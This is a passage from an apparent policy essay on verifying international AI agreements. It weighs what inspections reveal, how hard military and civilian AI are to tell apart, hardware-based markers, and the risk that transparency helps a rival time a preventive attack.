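Vaynman and Volpe compare this with nuclear inspections, which states accept partly because nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Checking an advanced AI model might mean seeing its algorithms, its training data and how people use it, which could expose both a company's most valuable secrets and weaknesses in its country's defences. This is why they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Fear of exposure can also backfire, as it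 did in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had reason to worry that weapons inspectors would reveal details of his conventional forces, but keeping the inspectors out made him look guilty.

AI may also make it harder to tell apart civilian and military equipment that inspectors can distinguish today. A drone network built to monitor crops could be adapted for battlefield reconnaissance, perhaps in hours rather than months. An uncrewed warship would not need the living quarters that help identify warships now, so it could look much like a cargo vessel fitted with AI navigation.

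Vaynman and Volpe do not think this is inevitable, because governments have made technologies easier to tell apart before. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to distinguish, although nobody did it to help inspectors. The "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose would do something similar on purpose, for example by requiring military AI to run on separate networks and special chips.

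A marker of this kind identifies systems whose owners want to comply. A cheating state could leave the marker off and call the system civilian, so inspectors would still need some way to look at civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe also require that any secret lead a cheat could gain be short and small, and that being first to AGI not give a state the means to eliminate its adversaries. Leaders would consider a preventive attack under nearly the opposite conditions, so the agreement would be easiest to reach when such an attack was already unlikely.

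RAND recommends trusted hardware and confidential computing, which processes data without revealing it to others, to reduce the drawbacks of openness. In principle, a chip could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without showing anyone the model. But the rival would have to trust the chip and would still learn nothing about computers outside the scheme.

### How openness could help an attacker

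More openness would prevent some attacks based on false alarms, but it could make others easier to plan. Mueller warns that transparency about AI development may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack. An inspector checking that a data centre is keeping to a limit may also learn how it is cooled, where its power comes in and which parts would be slow to replace.

Timing may be the more sensitive information. In the earlier illustration with a known date, the declining side did best by waiting until shortly before it lost power and then attacking. With accurate reports on a rival's progress, a real government could do the same. It would not attack three years too early, but it would know when its last chance had come. Debs and Monteiro expect perfect visibility to bring peace because the state that would grow stronger sees the danger and does not start its buildup.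 If an AI developer has already started, peace would depend on its willingness to stop.

Governments could limit what they disclose. For instance, two countries could report their total computing power each quarter without saying which site was running the largest job. This would be less useful to an attacker, but also to a government trying to find out whether its rival was months or years away from a threshold.
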